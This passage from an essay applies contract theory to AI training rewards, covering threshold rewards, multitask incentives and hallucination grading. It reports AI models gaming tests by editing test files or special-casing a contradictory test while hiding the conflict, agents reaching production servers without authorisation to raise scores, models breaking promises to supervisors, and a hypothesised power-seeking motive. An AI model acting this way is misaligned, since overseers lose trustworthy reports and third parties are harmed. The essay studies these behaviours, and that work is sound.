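| None | 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.60 | 0 |
| True utility: 0, 1, 2 | 0.21, 0.47, 0.32 | 1.10 | 0.26 |
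| Threshold: 0, 0, 2 | 0.31, 0.24, 0.45 | 1.15 | 0.41 |
| True utility times 1.26: 0, 1.26, 2.52 | 0.16, 0.45, 0.39 | 1.24 | 0.41 |

With the true utility as the reward, the average utility is 1.10. The middle response is worth only 1, so it lowers the average, and the trainer can raise the average to 1.15 by cutting that response's reward to zero. The middle response is still worth less than the new average, so the cut remains consistent with the threshold. Giving the middle response the full reward of 2 as well would yield an average of only 1.06.

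The reward in the last row exceeds the cap. It moves the policy as far from the base model as the threshold reward does, but gives the user higher average utility. In general, among all policies within a given divergence of the base model, the one with the highest average utility is the base model reweighted by the exponential of some multiple of the true utility. The threshold reward is optimal only because the program limits the range of the rewards. A trainer who could limit the divergence directly would use the true utility as the reward and adjust β, here from 1 to about 0.79.

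Wang and colleagues' example of the slanted and neutral answers can't separate these two explanations. With only two responses, the policy depends only on the difference between their rewards. The exaggerated rewards of 0 and 3 differ by 3. Tripling the true utilities of 1 and 2 also gives a difference of 3, so scaling alone would achieve the same gain.

### Tests of threshold rewards

To find the threshold for a prompt, Wang and colleagues draw ten responses from the base model and score each with a reward model that stands in for the user's utility. They estimate the average utility that the policy would deliver under a trial threshold, then raise or lower the threshold by bisection until it equals that average. Only one value satisfies this condition, so the search is quick. With a sharp threshold, a tiny change in score can change the reward from 0 to B, so in practice they use an S-shaped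 curve centred on the same point.

They tested the method only at inference time, steering a fixed model as it wrote instead of retraining it. One steering method, ARGS, scores candidate next tokens directly with the reward model. The other, controlled decoding, trains a second network to predict the final reward from each partial response. The researchers used two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3-8B and Llama3-8B-Instruct, and two public sets of prompts. Controlled decoding didn't improve Llama even with the original reward, which left six comparisons.

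Threshold rewards gave the highest average score in all six. With ARGS and Qwen on one set of prompts, for example, the average was 2.76 without steering, 3.23 with the original reward and 3.33 with the threshold reward. GPT-4 then compared pairs of responses to 300 prompts. On average, it rated the threshold reward's response as better or equal in 66.8 per cent of comparisons with the original reward, and in 69.6 and 66.7 per cent of comparisons with two simpler ways of rescaling it. The lowest rate in any comparison was 59.3 per cent. Because these rates include ties, the threshold reward won more often than the original, which won about a third of the time, only if fewer than about 34 per cent of their comparisons were ties.

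Part of the gain seems to come from where the threshold lies. In one setting, controlled decoding scored 3.10 with the original reward, 2.96 with a plain cap, 3.18 with a threshold at the base model's average and 3.37 with the balanced threshold. Wang and colleagues tuned the strength of the original reward before the comparisons, so the gain does not come from comparing against a reward that was too weak. The advantage held, sometimes only narrowly, when one reward model guided the writing and a different one scored it. Wang and colleagues did not test whether threshold rewards would help in training, and leave that to future work.

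### What an employer pays for and a trainer doesn't

Wang and colleagues map their program onto the standard contract model. The response is the outcome, the distribution over responses is the action, the reward model is the contract, and the KL penalty replaces the agent's cost of effort. The mapping works algebraically, but it loses several of contract theory's main trade-offs.

Rent is one of them. In the three-action example, the principal had to leave the agent a rent of 0.5. A principal who could pay in a currency that cost nothing would keep the whole expected output of 6. It could also offer 30 for the best outcome instead of 3, so that the agent would gain 9 more from action 3 than from action 2 and small errors would no longer matter. Likewise, with hidden types, a seller who didn't mind leaving rent to high-value buyers would have no reason to lower the quality of the cheaper product.

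The comparison also fails on insurance. In the Holmstrom–Milgrom model, noisy output weakens the best incentive only because the agent dislikes risk. A policy trained on expected reward is risk neutral, so noise gives no reason to weaken its incentive. Noise in the reward does still slow learning. The error in an average of n scores shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so a trainer needs four times as many samples if the noise's standard deviation doubles.

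The model also can't refuse the job, so the trainer faces no participation constraint. Limited liability no longer protects the agent's income. Wang and colleagues compare their lower limit of zero on rewards to the rule against negative pay, but adding the same amount to every reward leaves the policy unchanged, because the extra factor cancels in Z. Only the width of the permitted range matters, and the cap limits how far the trainer can push the policy.

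In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, Carlier and Davidson (2020) argue that the missing wage makes little difference, because computing power or some other resource could replace it in the models. That may be true of a deployed system that can accumulate resources and use them later, but it isn't true of a training reward. The learning algorithm uses that number to update the model, and the model cannot save or spend it.

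The trainer has other advantages over an employer. An employer sees one outcome per job and must infer the effort behind it. A trainer can run the same model on the same prompt a thousand times, restore an earlier version and examine its internal activations. The "action" in Wang and colleagues' mapping is a probability distribution, which the trainer can estimate as closely as the computing budget allows. An employer must also take a worker's tastes as given, whereas training changes whatever serves as the model's tastes. Enforcement is also simpler in training. Carlier and Davidson note that most contract models assume an effective court, which would be a poor assumption if human institutions were too weak to punish an AI. Training needs no court, because the update happens whether or not the model would have accepted the terms.

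### What limits the trainer instead

The trainer's first difficulty is measurement. Even a trainer who can offer rewards of any size without giving anything up can't induce an action if some mixture of other actions produces the same distribution of outcomes with less effort. Likewise, if a grader gives the same scores to a correct answer and to one that only looks correct, making the reward larger or smaller won't favour the correct one.

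Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2019), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a flawed reward to an incomplete contract, meaning one that doesn't cover every situation that matters. They find parallel reasons for both:

- Nobody can think of every circumstance in advance, and working out more of them costs time and money.
- Some things that matter are impossible to write into the terms. A court may be unable to verify them, or the trainer may have no method for teaching them.
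- The designer may leave gaps on purpose, expecting to revise the terms after learning more.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts, custom and shared norms fill them. An employee who is told to deliver a parcel quickly doesn't need a clause against knocking people over. Nothing comparable fills the gaps in a reward function unless the model has learned it, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield propose research on building systems that can fill these gaps as people do.

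*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy) describes another source of error. People often reward a means to their goal as though it were the goal, so their beliefs about how to succeed distort the reward. A trainer who believes that long explanations help students may reward length, and the policy will produce long explanations even where they don't help. Carroll's defence against unknown actions doesn't solve this problem either, because it requires paying a share of the true output, which the trainer can't measure.

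The comparison is also limited by search. In contract theory the agent knows all its options, even those the principal has never considered, whereas a training run can reinforce only the responses it samples. Suppose that one base-model response in a million exploits a flaw in the grader and earns a reward of 20β, while all the others earn nothing. The agent's exact best response would be to give that answer 99.8 per cent of the time, but a run that draws 10,000 responses has only a 1 per cent chance of sampling it. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, think this is why many current models probably finish training without some kinds of reward hacking that would have raised their scores. The trainer therefore benefits from the agent's incomplete search, and could lose that benefit by using a better search method or a longer run.

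The KL penalty plays the role of the cost of effort but exists for a different reason. An employer would like to reduce the worker's cost of effort. The trainer could set β to zero at any time but keeps the penalty because the reward is unreliable far from the base model. When Wang and colleagues strengthened an uncapped reward, the reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 rated the steered response at least as good as the base model's less than 40 per cent of the time. This did not happen when the reward for each token was tightly capped. An employment contract therefore balances incentives against risk, while the trainer balances increasing the reward against staying close enough to the base model for the reward to be reliable.

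Contract theory also has little work on agents more capable than their principals. Carlier and Davidson searched extensively and asked contract theorists, but found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They add that results depend heavily on each economic model's assumptions, so a finding about human employment may not carry over to AI even when the two problems look alike.

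### Does the model pursue the reward?

The bilevel program describes the agent as maximising expected reward. A well-known objection is that reward need not be the goal of the model that training produces. A typical reinforcement learning algorithm uses the reward for a sampled response to adjust the model's weights, making similar responses more or less likely. This process does not require the finished model to represent the reward, let alone value it.

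*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a standard example in which an agent was rewarded for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of a video-game level. The agent learned to run to the right, not to look for the coin. Both habits earned full reward in training, so the reward could not favour either. By the same reasoning, selecting for high reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies high reward.

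The usual reply is that the program only requires the agent to behave as if it were maximising. An economist who models shoppers as maximising utility claims only that their choices fit the model, not that they calculate utility. Mallen and Shlegeris likewise use an AI's motives to predict outputs from inputs, without making claims about mechanisms inside the network. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the language model's weights never changed. The steering procedure did the reweighting, and the formula for the best response described the combined system without requiring any part of it to have a motive.

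This reply works for the situations that training covers, provided that training gets close to the maximum. It fails beyond them because the agent's objective averages the reward over only the training prompts, so what a policy does on any other prompt doesn't affect its score. All policies that agree on the training prompts are tied, whatever they do elsewhere. The closed form ruled out ties on a single prompt, but it doesn't rule them out on prompts that the trainer left out. Adopting the optimistic convention here would mean assuming that the model generalises as the trainer hopes. Contract theorists can defend that convention because a small change in the terms breaks the tie, but no change in the reward can break a tie between policies that differ only where the trainer never applies it.

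### What each view predicts outside training

Mallen and Shlegeris describe several motives that could all produce the maximum reward in training but different behaviour in deployment. The table adds the motive that developers intend.

| What drives the policy | Likely behaviour outside training |
|---|---|
| Reward itself, or the grader's approval | Does whatever it believes would earn reward in the new situation |
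| A long-term goal, with reward as a means of reaching deployment | Cooperates while this helps, then seeks power or resources |
| Many narrow habits that each earned reward | Repeats the habits where they apply, with no general aim that would predict the rest |
| The developers' intentions | Follows those intentions even where a grader would reward something else |

The intended motive is at a disadvantage whenever the reward is flawed, because a policy that exploits the flaw scores higher. Mallen and Shlegeris expect narrow habits to matter less as training becomes more varied. In an unfamiliar task, a model with no suitable habit may still know what would earn reward, and training then strengthens a general motive to earn it. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward, one habit for each may be enough. A model that has changed little since pretraining will mostly behave as pretraining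 led it to. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up, adds that motives may change after training, as a model reflects or exchanges information with others.

Experiments can distinguish some of these motives. For instance, developers could credibly offer high reward for harmful behaviour. A model that seeks reward would accept, even knowing that the developers would then try to train the tendency away, while one that seeks long-term influence would decline in order to avoid detection.

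Højmark and colleagues, in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), tested how far a model's behaviour depends on what it believes a grader rewards. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents, such as news articles and academic papers. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and company leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The researchers used documents because a model might disbelieve a statement in the prompt or recognise it as a test. Setting the grader against another authority helped rule out the possibility that the documents had merely made one behaviour more prominent.

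In the main honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then complete its task only by using it. The researchers compared an early and a late version from a training run for OpenAI's o3, both from before any safety training.

| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
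|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to write a loop or a more compact expression. Averaged over 14 coding tests, versions from later in training followed the grader's preference more, while their preferences between other authorities changed comparatively little. To check the method, they applied it to a copy of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit its graders. This copy shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

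These results count against the strongest form of the objection, in which reward plays no part in the finished policy. They also suggest why the objection fits language models less well than agents in simple games. A language model can learn what a grader is from the text it is first trained on, so later training can reinforce thoughts about graders. But the trend varied between tests, and the o3 versions had not received the safety training that a released model does. The measure also doesn't distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to protect another goal.

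The designer needs to know how the model would respond to a new reward before any further training. An employee can respond to a new contract as soon as they read it. A model that pursues reward would likewise respond once it learned of the new reward, so the designer could apply the incentive constraints to it in new situations. The constraints would use the model's beliefs about the reward instead of the actual reward, as with the agent who misjudged the chance of success. A model made up of narrow habits would behave as before until further training changed those habits.

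## What hidden-action theory suggests about training rewards

Anyone who designs a training reward has to decide what to measure and how much weight to give each measurement. Contract theory addresses the first decision with the informativeness principle and the second with the multitask model. Economists derived both for employers who pay money to workers who dislike risk, so only part of each carries over to a trainer.

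### Which signals belong in the reward

According to the informativeness principle, a signal belongs in the contract if and only if it carries information about the agent's action beyond what the other signals carry. Holmstrom proved this in the 1979 paper that contains the payment condition. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a version for problems where that approach may fail.

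Holmstrom's Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond* (2016), explains the principle with two effort levels. As with a single output, the best payment depends only on the likelihood ratio q_H(z, s)/q_L(z, s), where q_H and q_L are the joint probabilities of output z and a second signal s under high and low effort. If the ratio changes with s for a given z, the payment should depend on s too. Otherwise, basing pay on s only adds risk.

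Suppose a householder's precautions make a break-in less likely but have no effect on how much a burglar takes. The insurer should then charge the householder a fixed amount after any break-in and cover the rest of the loss, because the break-in gives some information about the precautions and the size of the loss adds none.

A colleague's results can belong in a worker's contract even though the worker doesn't control them, because they help show how much of the worker's own result was luck. Similarly, some training methods, such as Group Relative Policy Optimization, compare the reward for each solution with the average for a group of solutions to the same problem. This filters out the problem's difficulty and speeds up learning.

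An extra signal matters more when the existing one can't separate good conduct from bad. Suppose a model can either derive the answer to a mathematics problem or recall it and invent the working, and both methods give the right answer 90 per cent of the time. No reward based on the answer alone can favour derivation. The trainer then adds a checker that accepts 80 per cent of right answers with sound working and 30 per cent of those without. If the trainer rewards only right answers that the checker accepts, derivation is rewarded 72 per cent of the time and recall 27 per cent.

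Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, found signs that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on a reward for correct final answers was recalling some answers. Some of its solutions contained "miracle steps", where the correct result appears after working that doesn't lead to it. When the model had to answer these problems without any working, the correct answer was among its top 64 candidates for 83 per cent of them, compared with 63 per cent of problems where its solution was correct but unsound in some other way.

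They also trained the same base model on a score for the whole solution, which a reward model assigned using a marking scheme for each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly reasoned solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7 per cent with the answer-only reward to 62.6 per cent. Miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, although errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the working was more detailed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the marking schemes and produced the scores used to train the reward model, so some of the gain may come from using a strong model's judgements and not from marking the working.

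*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to check each step of a solution before giving a verdict on the whole, and used the verdict as the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter model. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 47.4 per cent, compared with 43.9 per cent when the reward came from checking the final answer against the known one. Most of the gain depended on the checker explaining its judgement of each step. With a checker that only marked steps right or wrong, accuracy was 44.1 per cent.

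Both studies replaced the answer check with a new signal, but under the principle a designer would use both as long as each added information. The principle also assumes a fixed link between action and signal, but a learner may change the signal without changing the conduct it was meant to reveal.

### One measured task and one unmeasured task

Often no signal exists for part of what the designer wants. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses proposals to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would focus on the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

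In the model, a teacher puts effort y₁ into basic skills, which a test measures with noise of variance σ², and effort y₂ into higher-order thinking, which nothing measures. The efforts are worth B(y₁, y₂) to the school and cost the teacher C(y₁, y₂). Subscripts on B and C denote derivatives, so B₁ is the marginal value of effort on basic skills. C₁₂ is the rate at which effort on one task raises the marginal cost of effort on the other. The tasks are substitutes if C₁₂ is positive and complements if it is negative.

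The teacher receives a fixed payment plus α times the test score. As in the single-task linear contract, the school chooses α to maximise the joint gain, B − C − rα²σ²/2, where r is the teacher's risk aversion. The teacher sets C₁ = α and C₂ = 0. Effort on the unmeasured task can still be positive, because teachers enjoy some of their work and would do it without a bonus. A small increase in α changes the two efforts according to

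> C₁₁ dy₁ + C₁₂ dy₂ = dα and C₁₂ dy₁ + C₂₂ dy₂ = 0.

The second equation gives dy₂ = −(C₁₂/C₂₂) dy₁, so if the tasks are substitutes, effort on the unmeasured task falls. Putting this into the first equation gives dy₁/dα = 1/D, where D = C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂. At the best α, the net value of the change in effort equals the cost of the extra risk:

> (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ − α)/D = rσ²α.

The −α on the left is the teacher's marginal cost of effort on basic skills. The marginal cost of the other task is zero. Solving for α gives

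> α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

When B₁ = B₂ = C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and rσ² = 1, the best weight is 0.5 if the tasks don't interact, the same as for a single task. It falls to 0.29 if they are substitutes with C₁₂ = 0.5, and rises to 0.86 if they are complements with C₁₂ = −0.5. Better measurement only partly restores the incentive when the tasks are substitutes. Even with a perfectly accurate test, the best weight is 0.5, compared with 1 for a single task.

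If the unmeasured task is valuable enough, the formula gives a negative weight, which would reward teachers for lower test scores. Teachers could easily lower their pupils' scores, so the school would do best to pay no bonus.

The effect is strongest when the agent can move a single stock of attention freely between tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's example, a homeowner can measure whether a building contractor finishes on time, but not the care and courtesy without which the job is worthless. Any bonus for punctuality draws all the contractor's attention to punctuality. The best contract is therefore a fixed payment, even if the contractor is risk-neutral. Without a bonus, the contractor has no preference about how to divide attention between the tasks and is willing to follow the homeowner's wishes.

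### What remains when reward and effort are free

With free reward and a risk-neutral policy, the cost of risk drops out. If the trainer also ignores the agent's cost of effort, only B matters, and its slope is

> dB/dα = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂)/D.

D is positive because the cost function is convex, so the sign depends on the numerator. In the example with substitutes, the numerator is 0.5, so the trainer should keep raising the weight past 0.29 as long as those values hold. The only remaining reason for a weak incentive is the harm to the unmeasured task. The contractor result doesn't change, because it depends on how a bonus redirects attention, not on the cost of pay or risk.

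Another argument for weak incentives largely disappears when the trainer ignores the agent's cost of effort. George Baker showed in 1992 that incentives should be weaker when the performance measure doesn't match the principal's aim. In Holmstrom's version, the principal values only one activity, but the measure is the sum of that activity and a second, which amounts to manipulation. If each activity costs the agent half the square of its effort and the reward puts weight α on the measure, the agent puts effort α into both. The joint gain is α − α², which is highest at α = 1/2, whereas without manipulation the best weight would be 1. This result doesn't depend on noise or risk aversion. But a trainer who ignores the cost of effort cares only about the useful activity, which keeps increasing with α, so manipulation matters only if it does harm or takes resources away from useful work.

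The harm can be large. At the American bank Wells Fargo, some managers with demanding sales targets opened accounts without customers' knowledge. Holmstrom reports that the accounts earned the bank about $2.6 million and led to $185 million in penalties. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) reports that in July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation gained unauthorised access to the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while searching for ways to improve their scores.

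For a policy under a KL penalty of weight β, the multitask effect takes a simple form. Let s be the measured score of a response, v its true value and αs the reward. Differentiating the formula for the best response gives

> d(average v)/dα = Cov(s, v)/β,

where the covariance is over the responses that the policy currently gives. A heavier weight therefore helps as long as higher-scoring responses tend to be better. The ratio −C₁₂/C₂₂ in the teacher's problem corresponds to the covariance between the measured and unmeasured qualities, divided by the variance of the measured one.

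Suppose a base model gives poor responses half the time, good ones 49 per cent of the time, and ones that fool the grader 1 per cent of the time. Their scores are 0, 1 and 2, and their true values are 0, 1 and 0. With β = 1, the results are:

| Weight α | Good responses | Responses that fool the grader | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49% | 1% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 70% | 4% | 0.78 | 0.70 |
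| 2 | 78% | 12% | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 47% | 52% | 1.51 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 11% | 89% | 1.89 | 0.11 |

The true value peaks close to α = 2, where the covariance reaches zero. So the best weight can be moderate even when reward is free. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern and traces it to kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data.

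### A theorem about reward hacking, and a test of it

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model directly to AI and conclude that reward hacking is a structural equilibrium, not a bug that developers can correct. They start from five axioms:

- The quality of an output has at least two dimensions.
- The evaluation reduces these to a smaller number.
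- The agent's allocation of effort responds to the evaluation.
- The agent's resources are finite.
- When an agent can combine tools, the number of quality dimensions grows with the number of pairs of tools.

The agent divides a fixed amount of effort among the dimensions, and effort eᵢ on dimension i produces quality gᵢ(eᵢ), with diminishing returns. The designer gives that dimension a true weight wᵢ, but the agent behaves as though the weight were

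> w̃ᵢ = φrᵢ + (1 − φ)wᵢ if the evaluation measures dimension i, and (1 − φ)wᵢ if it doesn't.

Here rᵢ is the weight in the reward, and φ, between 0 and 1, is how much the evaluation, rather than the designer's real aim, drives the agent.

The main proposition is that the agent puts less effort into unmeasured dimensions than the designer would choose, which leaves the designer worse off. In the proof, unmeasured dimensions have the lowest ratio of effective weight to true weight, so if the agent put at least the ideal effort into them, it would also put at least the ideal effort into every other dimension, and more than the ideal into the measured ones. The total would then exceed the effort available.

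Wang and Huang call the ratio Dᵢ = w̃ᵢ/wᵢ the distortion index. They propose computing it before deployment from the reward model's gradients and estimates of what the designer values. According to one of their corollaries, when all dimensions have the same production function, the agent over-invests in a measured dimension exactly when its index is above 1.

A small example contradicts this corollary. Let there be three dimensions, each with a true weight of 1, and let g(e) = 2√e. The evaluation measures the first two, with reward weights of 1.2 and 5, and φ is 0.5. The effective weights are then 1.1, 3 and 0.5. At the agent's optimum, w̃ᵢ/√eᵢ is the same for every dimension, so effort is proportional to the square of the effective weight.

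| Dimension | Distortion index | Ideal share of effort | Agent's share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, measured | 1.1 | 33% | 12% |
| 2, measured | 3 | 33% | 86% |
| 3, unmeasured | 0.5 | 33% | 2% |

The first dimension has an index above 1 but receives about a third of its ideal effort, because the reward overvalues it only slightly, overvalues the second dimension much more, and the two compete for the same effort. The opposite can also happen. If the evaluation measures only the first dimension, with a reward weight of 0.8, the effective weights are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. The first dimension then receives 62 per cent of the effort even though its index is below 1.

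The index is still useful for comparing dimensions. The agent over-invests in a dimension when its index exceeds a threshold that depends on all the weights, which is about 1.87 in the table's example. When every dimension receives some effort, the one with the highest index gets too much and the one with the lowest gets too little. Wang and Huang's account of sycophancy, in which a model tells users what they want to hear, therefore still holds, because it compares the weights on user satisfaction and accuracy. Their account of overlong answers doesn't follow, because it relies only on an index above 1.

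The axioms alone don't make distortion inevitable either. A grader that returned the true weighted quality as a single number would satisfy the second axiom, since one is fewer than the number of dimensions, and would cause no distortion. The proof rules out such graders by assuming that unmeasured dimensions have no effect on the reward. Distortion depends on whether the score ranks outputs correctly, however many numbers it contains.

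Wang and Huang also argue that hacking worsens without bound as agents gain tools, because the number of tool pairs grows faster than developers can extend the evaluation. Their assumptions do imply that coverage falls, but lower coverage doesn't always increase distortion. If the evaluation measured nothing, all the effective weights would be proportional to the true ones, and the agent would divide its effort ideally.

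Suppose that each tool and each pair of tools adds one dimension, and that evaluators measure five dimensions per tool. The production function stays the same, with effective weights of 3 on measured dimensions and 0.5 on the rest.

| Tools | Quality dimensions | Share that the evaluation measures | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 3% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 29% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 10% |

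The loss rises and then falls, because at these weights the few measured dimensions can't draw most of the effort away from the many others. Every dimension in the model is valuable and the agent can only neglect some of them, so the model doesn't cover an agent that breaks into a server to raise its score. The fall in loss is therefore no reassurance about agents with many tools. Wang and Huang discuss agents that undermine their own evaluation, but only as a conjecture.

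### Reward hacking measured in 2025 and 2026

Ozer and Nti gave AI agents 20 small Python tasks, each with a written specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For example, the specification for a palindrome checker said to ignore case and punctuation, but one test expected it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Ozer and Nti told the agents to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, and said that a task counted as accepted once all the tests passed. They counted an episode as cheating if the agent edited the test file or wrote code that passed the contradictory test. Each model completed 120 episodes.

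| Model | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 69% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86% |

The three models that cheated recognised the conflict in their reasoning 95 per cent of the time but clearly reported it only 27 per cent of the time. These models fit the multitask pattern, with passing the tests as the measured task and following the specification as the unmeasured one. The two Claude models don't fit it here, though they may fall short on qualities that the study didn't examine. Wang and Huang's theorem is compatible with every rate in the table, because it gives no value for φ. To use it to predict anything about a particular model, someone would have to estimate φ separately, for instance by comparing the model's behaviour with and without evaluation.

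Ozer and Nti then added one sentence giving the specification priority over any test that contradicted it. Cheating disappeared in all 280 episodes, across these five models and two others. The training rewards hadn't changed, so much of the behaviour must have depended on how the models interpreted conflicting instructions. In some cases of apparent cheating, the models may have been guessing which instruction mattered more, although that doesn't excuse hiding the conflict. A notice that a human auditor would review every file change had no significant effect after correction for multiple comparisons. The study examined finished models, so it can't show which training rewards produced the differences between them.

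Evidence from training fits the multitask model more closely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a reward model trained to write critiques and rewarded for matching human ones. When the match depended on how many of the human points it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques, and its training reward rose while its benchmark results got worse. The researchers then used a measure that also penalised irrelevant points. In longer runs, the model repeated identical critiques, which raised the reward for its critiques while the reward for its final judgements fell. To address this, the researchers had the scoring model check for repetition first.

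Larger models also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Mang and colleagues collected 32 problems that their small model had solved only by unsound reasoning. On these problems, they found unsound reasoning behind 4 of 29 correct answers from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. These rates are probably higher than on ordinary problems because of how the set was chosen.

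How much this matters depends on how capable the agent is. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note that most reward hacking in earlier research was benign and that developers could typically fix it by changing the objective. They prove that, under certain conditions, a highly capable agent with a fixed objective that judges only outcomes causes a catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount both avoids the catastrophe and produces valuable results. Similarly, in the grader example, more optimisation against a fixed, flawed score helps only up to a point.

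### Gaps in the contract, and qualities that improve together

In the multitask model, the designer knows every task but cannot measure some of them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison with incomplete contracts adds tasks and circumstances that the designer never thought of. Nobody can compute a distortion index for a dimension that the designer has not identified. In the coding experiment, the instructions lacked a rule about which instruction took priority. The researchers fixed this by adding one sentence, but only because they had created the conflict and knew where it was.

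Employers also use rules where they can't measure performance. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a firm should restrict workers' outside activities most when it has trouble measuring their work for the firm. A trainer can likewise make a test file read-only. This prevents edits without changing the reward, but a model can still write code that handles one test as a special case. Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the remaining tasks to another. In AI, this would mean training one model hard on work that a program can check, and using another, with weaker optimisation, for work that needs judgement.

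The most hopeful reply to the multitask argument is that good qualities often improve together. More careful reasoning can make an answer both more accurate and more coherent, so a reward for accuracy alone may improve both. Wang and Huang agree that such links reduce the distortion but argue that some under-investment remains where the links are imperfect. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula, the measured task gets a heavier weight when the tasks are complements, as in the rise from 0.5 to 0.86. Mang and colleagues' results suggest that sound working and correct answers are complements, at least in mathematics. Their marking-scheme reward replaced the answer check, yet it also raised the share of problems with a correct final answer.

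Links of this kind may weaken as training changes the model's responses, as in the grader example, where the covariance starts positive and then turns negative. A trainer can check for this during a run by having people judge the unmeasured quality of a small sample of current responses. Once the higher-scoring responses in the sample are no better than the rest, increasing the weight further will not help.

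## What hidden-type theory suggests about honest reports from trained models

A language model's answer to a question has some chance of being right, which the user can't see. In hidden-type terms, this chance is the model's type and the answer is a report. A trainer wants rewards that make an honest report a best response. Unlike the seller in the two-buyer example, who never learned what the product was worth to anyone, the trainer can check the answer afterwards for many questions and let the reward depend on the result.

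### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Suppose a model's best answer is correct with probability p. Under right-or-wrong grading, a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. Answering is worth p on average and abstaining is worth 0, so guessing is the best response however unsure the model is. If the grader deducts t/(1 − t) points for each error, answering is worth

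> p − (1 − p)·t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Answering has a positive expected score only if p, the probability that the answer is correct, exceeds t. With t = 0.75, for example, an error loses 3 points, so a model that is 60 per cent sure does better to abstain. A grader who awards t points for abstaining and deducts nothing for errors creates the same incentive.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, use this argument to explain why models keep stating plausible falsehoods. They trace the errors to pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. They expect a pretrained model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong if 20 per cent of the birthdays in its training text appear only once. Later training could teach the model to abstain, but developers compare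 models on benchmarks that give no credit for abstaining. The paper examines ten popular benchmarks, nine of which grade answers as right or wrong. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, illustrates the problem with two models' results on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last column below adds the score each model would get if it lost 1 point for each error.

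| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | −4 |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −51 |

On accuracy alone, o4-mini is slightly ahead of GPT-5-mini, although it makes nearly three times as many errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a successor paper in *Nature*, suggests that this lead comes from o4-mini's greater willingness to guess. In its own run of the standard test, GPT-5-mini got 16.0 per cent right and o4-mini 20.6 per cent. When instructed always to answer, GPT-5-mini got 21.8 per cent right and o4-mini 20.2 per cent.

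The *Nature* paper also tested a simple way to reduce hallucinations on four larger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, then abstained if it judged the two answers inconsistent.

| Model | Accuracy | Accuracy with the consistency check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | Same score with the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
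| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer would reject the check if they ranked models by accuracy, but adopt it if they applied the penalty. The paper recommends stating the penalty in the question, but the check also raised all four scores when the models weren't told about the penalty being applied. Stating it mostly helped the models that had no check. Without the check, GPT-5 scored 0.05 when the penalty was unstated and 0.18 when it was stated.

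### Objections to the grading argument

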